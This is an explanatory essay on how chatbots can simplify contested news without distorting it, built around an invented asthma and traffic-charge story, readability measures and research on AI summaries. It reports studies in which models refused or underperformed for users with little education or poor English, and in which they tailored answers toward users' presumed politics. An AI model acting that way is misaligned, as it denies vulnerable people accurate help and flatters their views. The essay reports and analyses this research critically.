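# How chatbots can explain contested news simply without distorting it

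## Why people ask chatbots to explain the news

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in conversation. They run on large language models, which learn to write from an enormous amount of text. People ask chatbots about homework and medical worries, and a growing number ask about the news. They paste in an article and ask what it means, or ask why a court has blocked a new law. The chatbot replies within seconds with several paragraphs in ordinary language, and they can ask about anything they still don't understand.

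Much of the news that people want explained is technical, disputed, or both. A story about a new drug or a clean-air rule usually rests on research that few readers could judge for themselves, and people may also disagree about what to do. Most readers of such a story are laypeople, meaning people without specialist knowledge of the subject. (A heart surgeon reading about interest rates is a layperson.) An explanation for them has to be fairly short and plain, or many will not finish it. It also has to be correct and free of distortion, which is any change, addition or omission that leads readers to a conclusion the source does not support. Even an explanation made up entirely of true sentences can distort. Journalists and science writers have long dealt with this problem. Chatbots now do the same work on request, on any subject, and no editor reads the answer before the user does.

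### Who gets news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute surveys news audiences around the world every year for its *Digital News Report*. In the 2026 edition, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. According to the report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 1% call AI their main source of news, so most people who use chatbots for news use them to supplement other sources. Use falls with age, from 17% in the youngest group to 5% in the oldest.

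The share of people counted as users depends heavily on the question asked. The Reuters Institute found 4% in the United Kingdom, the lowest of any country in its survey. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, interviewed 5,397 adults for its own 2026 study and found 21%, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). These figures could both be right. The Reuters Institute asks about the past week and counts only standalone chatbots, excluding the AI answers that search engines show. Ofcom asks about the past month, and it explains in its *News Report 2026* (2026) that it deliberately broadened what respondents think of as news to include news they come across in passing.

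Surveys from later in 2026 also show use rising from a low base. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, published in October, covered nine countries. In the six with earlier figures, 9% of respondents used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* by the report's lead author, Simon (2026). In the United States, Haner (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% the year before. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did.

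People who ask chatbots to explain the news generally don't struggle to follow it. Among those with an extreme interest in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the *Digital News Report*, attributed this on the institute's podcast, *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), to the prior interest it takes to open a chatbot and type something in. But people who are interested in the news may still need help with a particular subject. Someone who follows politics every day may have no idea how to read a study of asthma.

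Others get AI explanations without asking for them. Simon reports that 57% of people across the nine countries had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine within the past week. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes. Not all of these searches concern the news. In the spring of 2026, Google turned off its AI summaries for some news queries, especially those about breaking stories. But when the Reuters Institute tried queries about the Iran war, it found that Google still showed summaries for searches about the background to a story, where most of the explaining happens.

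### What they ask for, and how far they trust it

In 45 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute also asked people who use chatbots for news what they do with them. Respondents could give more than one answer.

| Use of chatbots for news | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 42% |
| Getting the latest news | 35% |
| Summarising news | 34% |
| Judging how reliable a news source is | 33% |
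| Making news easier to understand | 30% |

Users in Canada and the UK most often use AI to summarise the news, while those in Austria most often use it to make the news easier to understand. When the institute asked users about their motives, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, 39% said AI was faster than other ways of getting news, and 36% said they used it to summarise complicated stories.

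So people want more explanation with less reading. Better writing can provide both up to a point, but after that, more background means a longer answer. Readers seem to prefer speed. In the nine-country survey, 64% of those asked chose a faster and easier answer as a reason for using AI, while only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from elsewhere. The appetite for plainer news extends beyond chatbot users. In the same year's *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute found that respondents consider individual online creators easier to understand than traditional news outlets, but rate the creators lower on trustworthiness than on authenticity.

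People who use chatbots for news trust the answers more than people who don't. In the *Digital News Report*, 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Because non-users make up about nine tenths of the sample, the figure for all respondents is only 20%, well below the 37% who trust most news most of the time. Some people may come to trust chatbots by trying them and finding that they work, but the survey cannot separate this from the opposite explanation, that people who already trust chatbots are the ones who try them.

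In the October survey, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted it. That survey was separate from the one that found 44% a few months earlier and covered far fewer countries, so the two figures don't show that trust jumped. They do show that a sizeable share of users more or less accept the answers as given.

People ask chatbots about the news even though they notice errors. Of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes, according to Haner. This figure could be too high, because people may take a correct statement for an error when it contradicts what they believed, or too low, because they cannot report errors they missed.

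### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot's answer comes out of three stages of work, two of them long before anyone asks the question.

In the first stage, developers train a language model on a very large collection of text. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To predict well across millions of articles and books, it has to pick up grammar, many facts, and the habits of different kinds of writing, including how news explainers usually sound. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but not yet at answering questions.

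The second stage turns the model into an assistant. People compare or grade sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers the graders preferred more likely. Other AI systems now do part of the grading. This stage largely determines the model's tone and how readily it answers "it depends", and partly determines how long its answers are.

The third stage begins when the user types a question. The model's training text stops at some date, and news tends to come after it, so the chatbot often runs a web search first. The program fetches passages from several pages and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer one token at a time and usually adds links to the pages.

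An answer can go wrong at more than one point along this route. The search may turn up a poor article, and the chatbot may repeat its mistake exactly. Such an answer is faithful (it agrees with its source) but not accurate (it does not agree with the facts). The model may also depart from a sound article, because it writes what is likely to come next given all the text it has been given, and the article does not always support a likely sentence. The well-known extreme is the "hallucination", which Gulf Today's *Poll finds public turning to AI bots for news updates* (2025) explains as invented information that fits the patterns in the training data but is not true.

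Readers can look up a fact that a chatbot invents, but it is harder for them to do anything about a fact it should have included and didn't. Any short answer must omit most of what its sources contain. A specialist will notice that the margin of error is missing, while a layperson who sees a few smooth, seemingly complete paragraphs has no reason to suspect an omission. Follow-up questions, the most common use of chatbots for news, help less than one might hope, because readers can't ask about the margin of error unless they know there is one. Those who open the original article would often find the missing information there.

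### An invented story about traffic and asthma

A single example makes it easier to see what an explanation keeps and what it loses. The following news story is invented, as are the cities and the studies in it. A city has begun to charge the drivers of older, dirtier cars, and researchers have looked at what happened to children's asthma. The story makes six claims:

1. Scientists agree that traffic fumes worsen asthma.
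2. After the city began charging older cars, children's emergency visits for asthma fell from 50 to 44 per 10,000 children a year, or by 12%.
3. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 2% to 22%.
4. The study was observational and covered one city.
5. A study in another city found no clear change.
6. Residents disagree on whether the charge is fair to people on low incomes.

The story is short and simple, but its six claims are of different kinds. The first is a settled matter. The second is a measurement, given in two forms that sound different: six fewer visits for every 10,000 children, or a fall of 12%, since six is 12% of 50. Visits fell *after* the charge began, but the wording leaves open whether they fell because of it.

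Readers need the third and fourth claims to judge how far to rely on the second. A 95% interval is a range around a measured result, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies like this one, if the method's assumptions hold. Here the range is wide, from one to eleven fewer visits per 10,000 children, so the data suggest some fall but leave its size very uncertain. "Observational" means that the researchers recorded what happened without controlling who faced the charge. They could not introduce it in randomly chosen districts and compare those with the rest, so something else that changed at around the same time, such as a mild winter, might account for some or all of the fall.

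The fifth claim introduces a second result that does not match the first. This result is easy to misread, because "no clear change" may mean that the charge did nothing in the other city, or only that the study there was too small to detect a modest effect. The sixth claim is about how much a poor driver should have to pay for cleaner air. No study of hospital visits can settle that, though better asthma data might change some residents' minds.

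Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the story and is told, "A new charge on older cars has cut children's asthma emergencies by 12%." The answer is clear and easy to remember, and its number is correct. But it presents a fall that came after the charge as one caused by the charge, and it omits the width of the interval and the other city. Suppose another reader is told, "Experts are divided over whether charging older cars helps children with asthma, and many residents oppose it." This answer sounds more cautious, but it omits the agreement about traffic fumes and the measured fall. It also reduces the residents' argument about fairness to plain opposition, which reads like another reason to doubt the science.

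The first reader would probably conclude that the charge works, and the second that nobody knows anything. Both answers would be fluent and draw on the same six claims, and neither reader could tell from their answer alone that the other version was possible.

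## What makes an explanation simple, and for whom

Specialists in plain language judge a text by what readers can do with it, whereas people usually call a text simple when its words and sentences are short. *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1), a standard published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization, defines plain language as communication whose wording, structure and design let its intended readers easily find what they need, understand it and use it. A text is therefore plain only for particular readers, so a report on bond yields that is plain to a banker may be nearly useless to a nurse.

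The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* counts roughly 485 ideas in the standard. Only 7% are about word choice, and many of the others are about structure or helping readers find things. ISO also distinguishes plain language from easy language, which is for people who find reading difficult, for instance because of a health condition or limited fluency. Someone who asks a chatbot to "explain this simply" could want either.

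By this definition, finding out whether an explanation is plain means testing it on readers, as Google did with simplified texts. That takes time and money, so researchers often measure the text instead.

### Easier words, less content, more explanation

A writer can simplify a text by changing the wording, leaving content out or adding explanation. These methods affect the invented asthma story quite differently. In that story, a city began to charge a fee for older cars, and children's emergency visits for asthma then fell by 12%.

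Easier wording leaves the claims alone. "The study was observational" becomes "The researchers recorded what happened but did not run an experiment."

Leaving content out saves the reader more effort. Without the 95% interval and the study in the other city, the findings fit in one sentence: "After the charge began, children's emergency visits for asthma fell by 12%." That sentence is true and easy to follow, but readers no longer learn how uncertain the figure is.

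Adding explanation usually makes a text longer, but it can also make the text easier to understand. Many laypeople who read that the researchers did not run an experiment won't see why that matters. Another sentence would help them: "Visits might have fallen anyway, for example because the winter was mild."

People and language models seem to mix these methods differently. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared how human experts and two mid-sized models, Mistral-Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, simplified the abstracts of biomedical papers. The experts' versions were on average 9% longer than the originals, while the models' were 15% to 17% shorter, even though the models were told to work sentence by sentence and not to summarise. Larger or newer models might behave differently.

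### What a readability formula measures

The most popular measure of simplicity in research on plain-language summaries is the Flesch–Kincaid grade. It estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to follow a text, so a lower number means an easier text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "In one city, a charge on older cars may have led to fewer trips to hospital for children with asthma" has 20 words and 27 syllables, or 1.35 syllables per word. Its grade is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.35 − 15.59, or 8.1.

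Now suppose an editor cuts it to "A charge on older cars led to fewer trips to hospital for children with asthma." This version has 15 words and 21 syllables, or 1.4 syllables per word, and its grade is 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59, or 6.8. Either cut lowers the grade by itself:

| Version | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 20 | 27 | 8.1 |
| Without "may have" | 18 | 25 | 7.8 |
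| Without "in one city" | 17 | 23 | 7.0 |
| Without either | 15 | 21 | 6.8 |

The sentence now scores more than a grade easier on the formula. But "may have" and "in one city" were already easy to read, and removing them changed the claim from a possible effect in one place to a definite effect with no stated limit on where it applies.

Cutting such qualifiers doesn't even reliably lower the grade. If "The charge may have cut children's emergency visits for asthma in one city" becomes "The charge cut children's emergency visits for asthma", the grade rises from 7.6 to 8.2, because long words now make up more of the sentence and the formula doesn't measure the meaning of either version.

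Readability formulas are also a poor guide to what people find easy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. On a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match, the Flesch–Kincaid grade reached 0.16 and the best formula 0.37. One summary described acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease" and explained why the scientists wanted a new test for it. People rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above, probably because it used medical terms, even though it explained them.

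Cachola and colleagues had language models rate the same summaries, and the models' ratings matched people's more closely, at 0.45 to 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that model-based measures matched human judgements better than formulas did across five collections of texts, though the match was still far from perfect.

Other measures cover a single feature of a text. Jargon, for example, can be measured as the share of words that are not on the Dale–Chall list of 3,000 familiar English words. The Dale–Chall formula, which uses that list, can contradict Flesch–Kincaid. In the comparison by Githinji and colleagues, the models' versions scored about one grade easier than the experts' on Flesch–Kincaid but about three grades harder on Dale–Chall.

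Researchers can also count the separate facts in a text, usually with the help of a language model. If the asthma sentence lost "in one city", the count would probably fall. But it could easily stay the same if the sentence lost "may have", because those words change how firmly the sentence states a fact without adding another.

### Asking a chatbot for five levels

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (June 2026), Panigrahi and August studied what happens when users can set the complexity of a chatbot's answers. Sixteen people explored scientific and technical topics that were new to them, using both an ordinary chatbot and one with a slider that switched each answer between five levels of complexity.

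Thirteen of the 16 participants liked the flexibility. With the ordinary chatbot, seven typed instructions about how complex the answers should be. When participants moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. Ten said the levels should differ more.

Panigrahi and August then tested whether models could produce five distinct levels. They took expert-written reports answering 98 scientific questions and asked models to rewrite each report for five readers, from a college student to a senior researcher. A model succeeded on a question if the measure rose at each of the four steps between levels.

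| Model | Jargon rose | Facts rose | Length rose | All three rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The models could nearly always make an answer longer, but even the best one raised jargon across all the levels for only 46% of the questions. This test is strict because one step in the wrong direction fails the whole set. If each of the four steps were a coin toss, a model would get them all right about 6% of the time. By comparison, the best model showed a real but unreliable ability to adjust jargon, while GPT-5.1 did no better than chance.

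The study is less informative about people who want help with the news, because most participants were researchers or had a technical background, and even the lowest level addressed a college student. When Panigrahi and August changed the five readers to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert, the best score for jargon rose to 80%. Models are evidently better at writing for a child and an expert than for two kinds of researcher. The number of facts remained erratic, with a best score of 51%.

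For *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote explanations of things such as why leaves change colour, each meant for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Human judges who did not know the intended level identified it correctly for about half of these explanations, compared with 79% of those the researchers had picked from websites. Most of GPT-4's explanations read as if they were for high-school graduates.

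### When the answer depends on who asks

Unlike a newspaper, which prints one version of a story for everybody, a chatbot can write for one reader at a time, and there is good reason to. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) found that the plainest summaries of scientific papers worked best for people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more tended to skip parts of those summaries and did better with more complex versions. The plainest summaries also often contained less information.

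But a model that adapts its answer to the reader may change more than the wording. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 a short biography of a supposed user, followed by multiple-choice questions. The users differed in education, command of English and country of origin. One was a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who wrote in broken English.

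Accuracy fell for users with little education or poor English, and fell most for those with both. Claude 3 Opus had the largest drops. It answered 95.6% of school science questions correctly when given no user biography, 91.7% for an American with little schooling, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4's accuracy stayed within one percentage point in the same comparison.

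Some of Claude's losses were refusals. It declined to answer almost 11% of questions from poorly educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal it told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. The models are also long out of date. MIT News (2026) still called them "state-of-the-art" when it reported the study, because the paper had just appeared at a conference.

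Later tests had more mixed results. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar experiment on models including an older and a newer Claude. On biomedical questions, a self-description that suggested a beginning reader cut Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 40% to 31%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 53% to 51%. Other descriptions still reduced accuracy sharply. When the user came across as someone who believes things without checking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a set of obscure factual questions fell from 31.5% to 14.5%.

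Models from 2025 and 2026 can give less information to users who claim expertise. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking, in the words of 12 different users. They checked each answer for seven kinds of facts, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds than they gave novices. The gap was widest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave experts 2.7 kinds and novices 4.2. The models may have left out basic facts because a lung specialist would already know them. But the users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

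The way users write also reveals things about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 openly available models requests for writing help in more and less fluent English. The least fluent requests got markedly worse responses. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that second-language English and typing errors together generally lowered performance more than either did alone. Neither study was about news, but people reading the news in a second language are among those most likely to ask for a simpler version.

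A difference in complexity is harder to judge than a loss of accuracy. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that four models gave more complex explanations to students whose profiles mentioned a high income. In one model, the gap reached about 0.8 of a grade level. A poorer student may lose nothing if the simpler explanation is equally complete, but income is a bad reason to assume someone needs a simpler explanation.

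### Answers that follow the reader's politics

Politics is more delicate, because an answer can change with the reader's views and still contain no false statement. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, created one ChatGPT user with views typical of Republican voters in the United States and another with views typical of Democrats. Without stating a party, each user expressed opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, either in the settings where people tell ChatGPT about themselves or in conversations that it stored in its memory. The researchers then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects.

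The answers tended to fit the politics that ChatGPT had inferred. Answers for the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Both ways of supplying the opinions had similar effects. A third user, who had expressed no opinions, got answers most similar to those for the Democrat whose opinions were in the settings.

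This small study tested only one model, GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's answers vary somewhat between attempts anyway. It looked mostly at themes and vocabulary, so it does not show that ChatGPT told either side anything untrue. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) comes closer to showing that. In its tests, stored information about users draws models towards false answers that suit those users.

In the asthma story, a chatbot could tell a reader it assumes is conservative about the cost to poorer drivers, and one it assumes is progressive about the fall in emergency visits. Both would get true statements, but each would probably become more certain of what they already thought.

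### What may vary with the reader

Akpinar and colleagues argue that a chatbot may fit its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the factual content of the answer the same. This is easy to justify for questions with a settled answer, because the number of emergency visits is the same for every reader, even if some need a simpler text. The strength of the evidence doesn't depend on the reader either. If a study leaves open whether the charge caused the fall, a chatbot should tell both a schoolchild and a statistician that it "may have" done so.

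Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict. Most people who tried the complexity slider wanted less information at the lower levels, and an answer cannot give less information while keeping all the same facts. Some facts also matter only to some people. The parent of a child with asthma may want to know what to do on days when the air is bad, and the owner of an old van wants to know how much the charge is.

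Yousefi and colleagues offer a more workable version, a "factual floor" of core facts that every user should get when they are relevant to the question, while tone, vocabulary and further detail can vary. They wrote the floor for smoking into a short instruction and gave it to all six models. The models had named prescription medicines to teenagers far less often than to adults, and the instruction narrowed that gap by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Its effect on the total number of facts was less consistent, and in some models the total fell.

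The same experiment shows why even a floor needs exceptions. US guidelines do not recommend those medicines for minors, so the models had some reason to treat teenagers differently, and Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the floor should take age into account. The same reasoning does not justify an exception for a reader's politics, which don't affect whether a charge reduced asthma.

The minimum set of facts an explanation needs is harder to define for news than for medical advice. Doctors have official guidelines on how to quit smoking, but nobody publishes a list of the essential facts about yesterday's court ruling. Someone has to choose them, and in a political dispute people may disagree about the choice. A reasonable starting point is to include any fact that would change what the reader concludes. In the asthma story, two such facts are that the cause is in doubt and that the finding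 comes from a single city.

### One sentence, or several layers

The rule is hardest to follow when a reader asks for a single sentence, which has no room for all six claims in the asthma story. A chatbot could still write, "After one city began charging a fee for older cars, children's emergency visits for asthma fell, but it is not clear that the fee was the reason."

The sentence leaves out the 12%, the interval, the other city, the agreement about traffic fumes and the argument about fairness. It keeps the place, the direction of the change and the doubt about its cause. A doctor might prefer: "In a single-city observational study, the charge was associated with a 12% fall in paediatric asthma emergencies (95% interval 2% to 22%)." This version is more precise, but the two are compatible, and neither presents the charge as a proven success. If the reader had asked why residents are angry,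 the sentence would have to be about fairness.

A chatbot can follow such a sentence with more detail for those who want it. *PolicyStory* (Dar, Singh and Sen, 2025) describes a website that does this for Indian policy news. Each topic has a paragraph that takes 30 seconds to a minute to read, a longer account and a separate summary of the figures. The site also explains policy jargon in simpler terms. Users liked being able to choose how much to read and stressed the importance of citing credible sources. These opinions don't show how much anyone understood.

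The longer accounts also show a risk of adding material to make a text more readable. Dar and colleagues had a small language model write them as stories. The story on the 2023 defence budget usefully explains that capital outlay means money for new equipment or military buildings. But it also describes a senior official running a finger along the figures and muttering the total to his colleagues, which reads more like fiction than a news report.

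Layers keep the short answer in place and let the reader open whatever else seems useful. A slider replaces the whole answer with a simpler or more complex version, so a reader who stays at the lowest level may never find out what the others contain. Layers suit people who know little about the subject, provided that the labels describe what they would be missing. Readers have no reason to open a link labelled "Read more", but even those who never open one labelled "Why researchers are not sure the charge was the cause" learn that the cause is uncertain.

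## When shortening a story distorts it

A short version of a news story always loses something. It can meet one standard and fail another, though people who dislike it may use "wrong" and "misleading" interchangeably. An explanation is accurate if it agrees with the facts, faithful if it agrees with its source, and complete if it contains everything readers need to answer their question. It is misleading if readers who interpret it in the ordinary way come to believe something the source doesn't support.

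The table applies these standards to four short versions of the invented asthma story, in which children's emergency visits for asthma fell by 12% after a city began charging a fee for older cars. The 21% in one version is assumed to be a newspaper misprint that the chatbot copied.

| Short version | Accurate | Faithful | Complete | Not misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Visits fell by 12% after the charge began." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
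| "The charge cut visits by 12%." | Unknown | No | No | No |
| "Visits fell by 21% after the charge began." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Visits fell after the charge began, but the charge may not be the reason." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"Visits fell by 12% after the charge began" matches the article, but many readers will take it to mean that the charge caused the drop. "The charge cut visits by 12%" goes beyond the story, which leaves the cause open, though a chatbot that wrote it might be right by luck. No single sentence could be complete, but it can still avoid misleading readers, as the last version shows.

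Chatbots have also given answers that were faithful to their source but inaccurate. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), written by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC, lists errors that journalists found in chatbots' answers. In one, Microsoft's Copilot faithfully repeated a 2023 article's statement that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. By the time Copilot answered, NATO had 32 members, including Sweden.

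A summary can also be more accurate than its source. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) describe an article that gave a chapter title as the title of Anthony Fauci's memoir. An AI summary used the real title, which made it accurate but unfaithful to the article, and the researchers counted the correction as an error. A chatbot that corrects its source should tell readers so, or those who compare the two will probably think the chatbot made the mistake.

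### Is every simplification a falsehood?

Someone might object that no simplification can be accurate. A careful source states a finding together with the conditions under which it holds. To simplify the finding, a writer has to drop some of those conditions or replace exact terms with looser ones, which produces a different claim from the one the evidence supports. On this view, only the exact claim is true, so anyone who accepts the simple one has learned something false.

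Leaving something out doesn't always make a statement false. If "visits fell by 12%" is true, the weaker claim "visits fell" must be true too. But dropping a restriction makes a claim broader, so it may no longer be true. "Visits fell in one city that charged older cars" becomes "Visits fall when cities charge older cars", which covers many more cities and could easily be false. A writer can therefore cut precision fairly freely, but needs to be careful with words that limit a claim, such as "in one city" or "may".

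The argument is stronger against rounding and loose wording. If a chatbot describes a 12% fall as "one in eight", it changes the figure to 12.5%, which is strictly false.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that many simplifications are useful even though they are false. In *True Enough* (a 2004 paper and a 2017 book of the same title), she points out that scientists rely on statements they know to be untrue. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other, and most gases come close to following it under ordinary conditions. Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods". They are true enough when their inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand, and they help people understand by bringing out a feature that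 the real thing shares.

Some philosophers reply that the falsehood contributes nothing to the understanding, which comes from the truth that real gases behave *approximately* as the law describes. The two views lead to much the same advice for someone explaining the news. "One in eight" is true enough, because it is off by half a percentage point while the 95% interval in the asthma story is 20 points wide. Adding "about" makes it true. "The charge cut visits" is not true enough for a reader who wonders whether their own city should introduce a charge, because that reader wants to know what caused the drop.

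Laypeople also need more protection from approximations than scientists do. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows when it becomes too inaccurate to use, but a layperson can't tell which of a chatbot's sentences are approximations and may rely on one for a purpose it doesn't suit.

### True sentences that mislead

The sentence "Visits fell by 12% after the charge began" can mislead without containing an error. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that people normally assume a speaker is cooperating with them. They expect the speaker to give as much information as they need and no more, to have evidence for it, to keep to the point, and to be clear and orderly. They use these assumptions to work out what the speaker must mean, which often goes beyond the words. Grice called such an unstated meaning an implicature.

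In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The teacher praises only the student's English and regular attendance. Nothing in the letter is false, but readers will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because a cooperative referee would have included anything better they had to report.

The asthma sentence works in the same way. Readers expect the writer to keep to the point, so they infer that the charge it mentions probably had something to do with the fall. They also expect the writer to include the information they need, so when the sentence mentions no serious doubt about the cause, they infer that there probably is none. Neither inference is careless, and people could hardly hold a conversation without such inferences.

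Grice also proposed testing whether a meaning is implied or stated by trying to cancel it. "Visits fell after the charge began, though the charge may not be the reason" makes sense, so the first half only implies a cause. "The charge cut visits, though the charge may not be the reason" contradicts itself, because "cut" states a cause. A writer who notices an implied meaning can easily remove it, often with half a sentence.

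Even the order of the facts can affect what readers take from them. Xia and colleagues describe an article that opened with a fire being brought under control and then explained how it had started. AI summaries of it put the events in chronological order, starting with the outbreak. This changed none of the facts, but the study's measure of fear went up.

### A test for omissions

Grice's account explains why an omission can mislead, but writers also need a way to tell which omissions do. One simple criterion would be that leaving out a detail distorts the story if restoring it would change what the reader concludes or does. A writer can apply this by comparing what a reader would think or do after reading the story with and without the detail.

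The criterion gives a clear result in a real case from the EBU's toolkit. Asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. That is 11%, so readers would conclude that climate change seldom plays a part. But according to the source, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a detailed study, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. With one number restored, the conclusion is nearly reversed. (The 29 may not be typical of the rest, so 86% isn't a safe estimate for all 219 either.)

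In other cases the simple criterion gives the wrong result. Suppose a chatbot tells a van owner about the fall in asthma visits but not that the charge applies from Monday. Restoring the date might well change what the van owner does, but the chatbot hasn't given them a false idea about it, so its answer is incomplete rather than distorted. The criterion should therefore count only conclusions that the short version encouraged.

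Leaving out a detail distorts a story only if the detail would give readers a *good* reason to change their minds. Some readers would trust the study less if they knew that the lead researcher cycles to work, but this has no bearing on the hospital figures, so leaving it out doesn't distort the story.

Omissions can add up, too. A reader who learns about only the wide interval or only the other city will still have some doubt about the charge, but a reader who learns about neither may have none. A writer who tests each cut separately could approve every one and still produce a misleading answer, so the writer has to compare the whole short version with the whole story.

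A better criterion is that a short version distorts a story if it leads readers to a conclusion that the full story would give them good reason to abandon or stop acting on. This covers changed and added words as well as omissions. Applying it still takes judgement, because people draw different conclusions from the same words and a chatbot usually knows little about who is asking. But the focus is on the conclusions that readers commonly draw, which anyone can find out by showing the short version to a few readers.

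### Four per cent of whom?

People also drop details that matter when they summarise, such as which group a percentage describes. For its 2026 report, the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 of the markets it surveyed how often they click through from chatbots to the original news sources. Across all respondents, 4% said always or often, but only 9% use chatbots for news. Among those users, the share is therefore about 44% (4 ÷ 9), a rough estimate because both figures are rounded. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, reports a similar figure of 42%. The share among users ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

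The technology site The Decoder covered the same findings in *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The list of key points at the top gives 44% as the share of "active users" who trust AI-generated news, and the same sentence continues, "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". Readers will assume that the 4% is also a share of active users. Further down, the article correctly gives it as a share of all respondents and mentions the small number of users, though under a heading that says "almost nobody" clicks through.

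By the criterion above, the key point distorts the finding. Its readers will conclude that about one in 25 chatbot users regularly looks at the sources. The full story would give them good reason to revise that to about two in five, at least if people report their own habits accurately. The difference matters to publishers deciding whether chatbot links are worth anything, and to anyone wondering how often readers might catch a chatbot's mistake.

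The missing base also undermines the comparison with search engines (19%) and social media (17%). The Decoder's article attributes the gap partly to chatbots giving people an answer instead of a link. That may well be true, but these figures can't show it, because far more people get news from search engines and social media.

The 42% is self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that sounds better. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, which is still about six times the 4%.

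### Research summaries that claim too much

The Decoder's key point gave the right number but seemed to apply it to the wrong group. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for a similar problem in summaries of scientific papers. They tested for overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding more broadly than the evidence allows. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles.

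Two coders read the conclusions of each text and looked for three signs of a broad claim:

- a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", where the study had measured particular people
- the present tense, where the study reported in the past tense what had happened to its participants
- a recommendation, where the study only described a result

The newer models were tested on medical abstracts. The request for accuracy was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

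| Text | Broad conclusions after a simple request | Broad conclusions after a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

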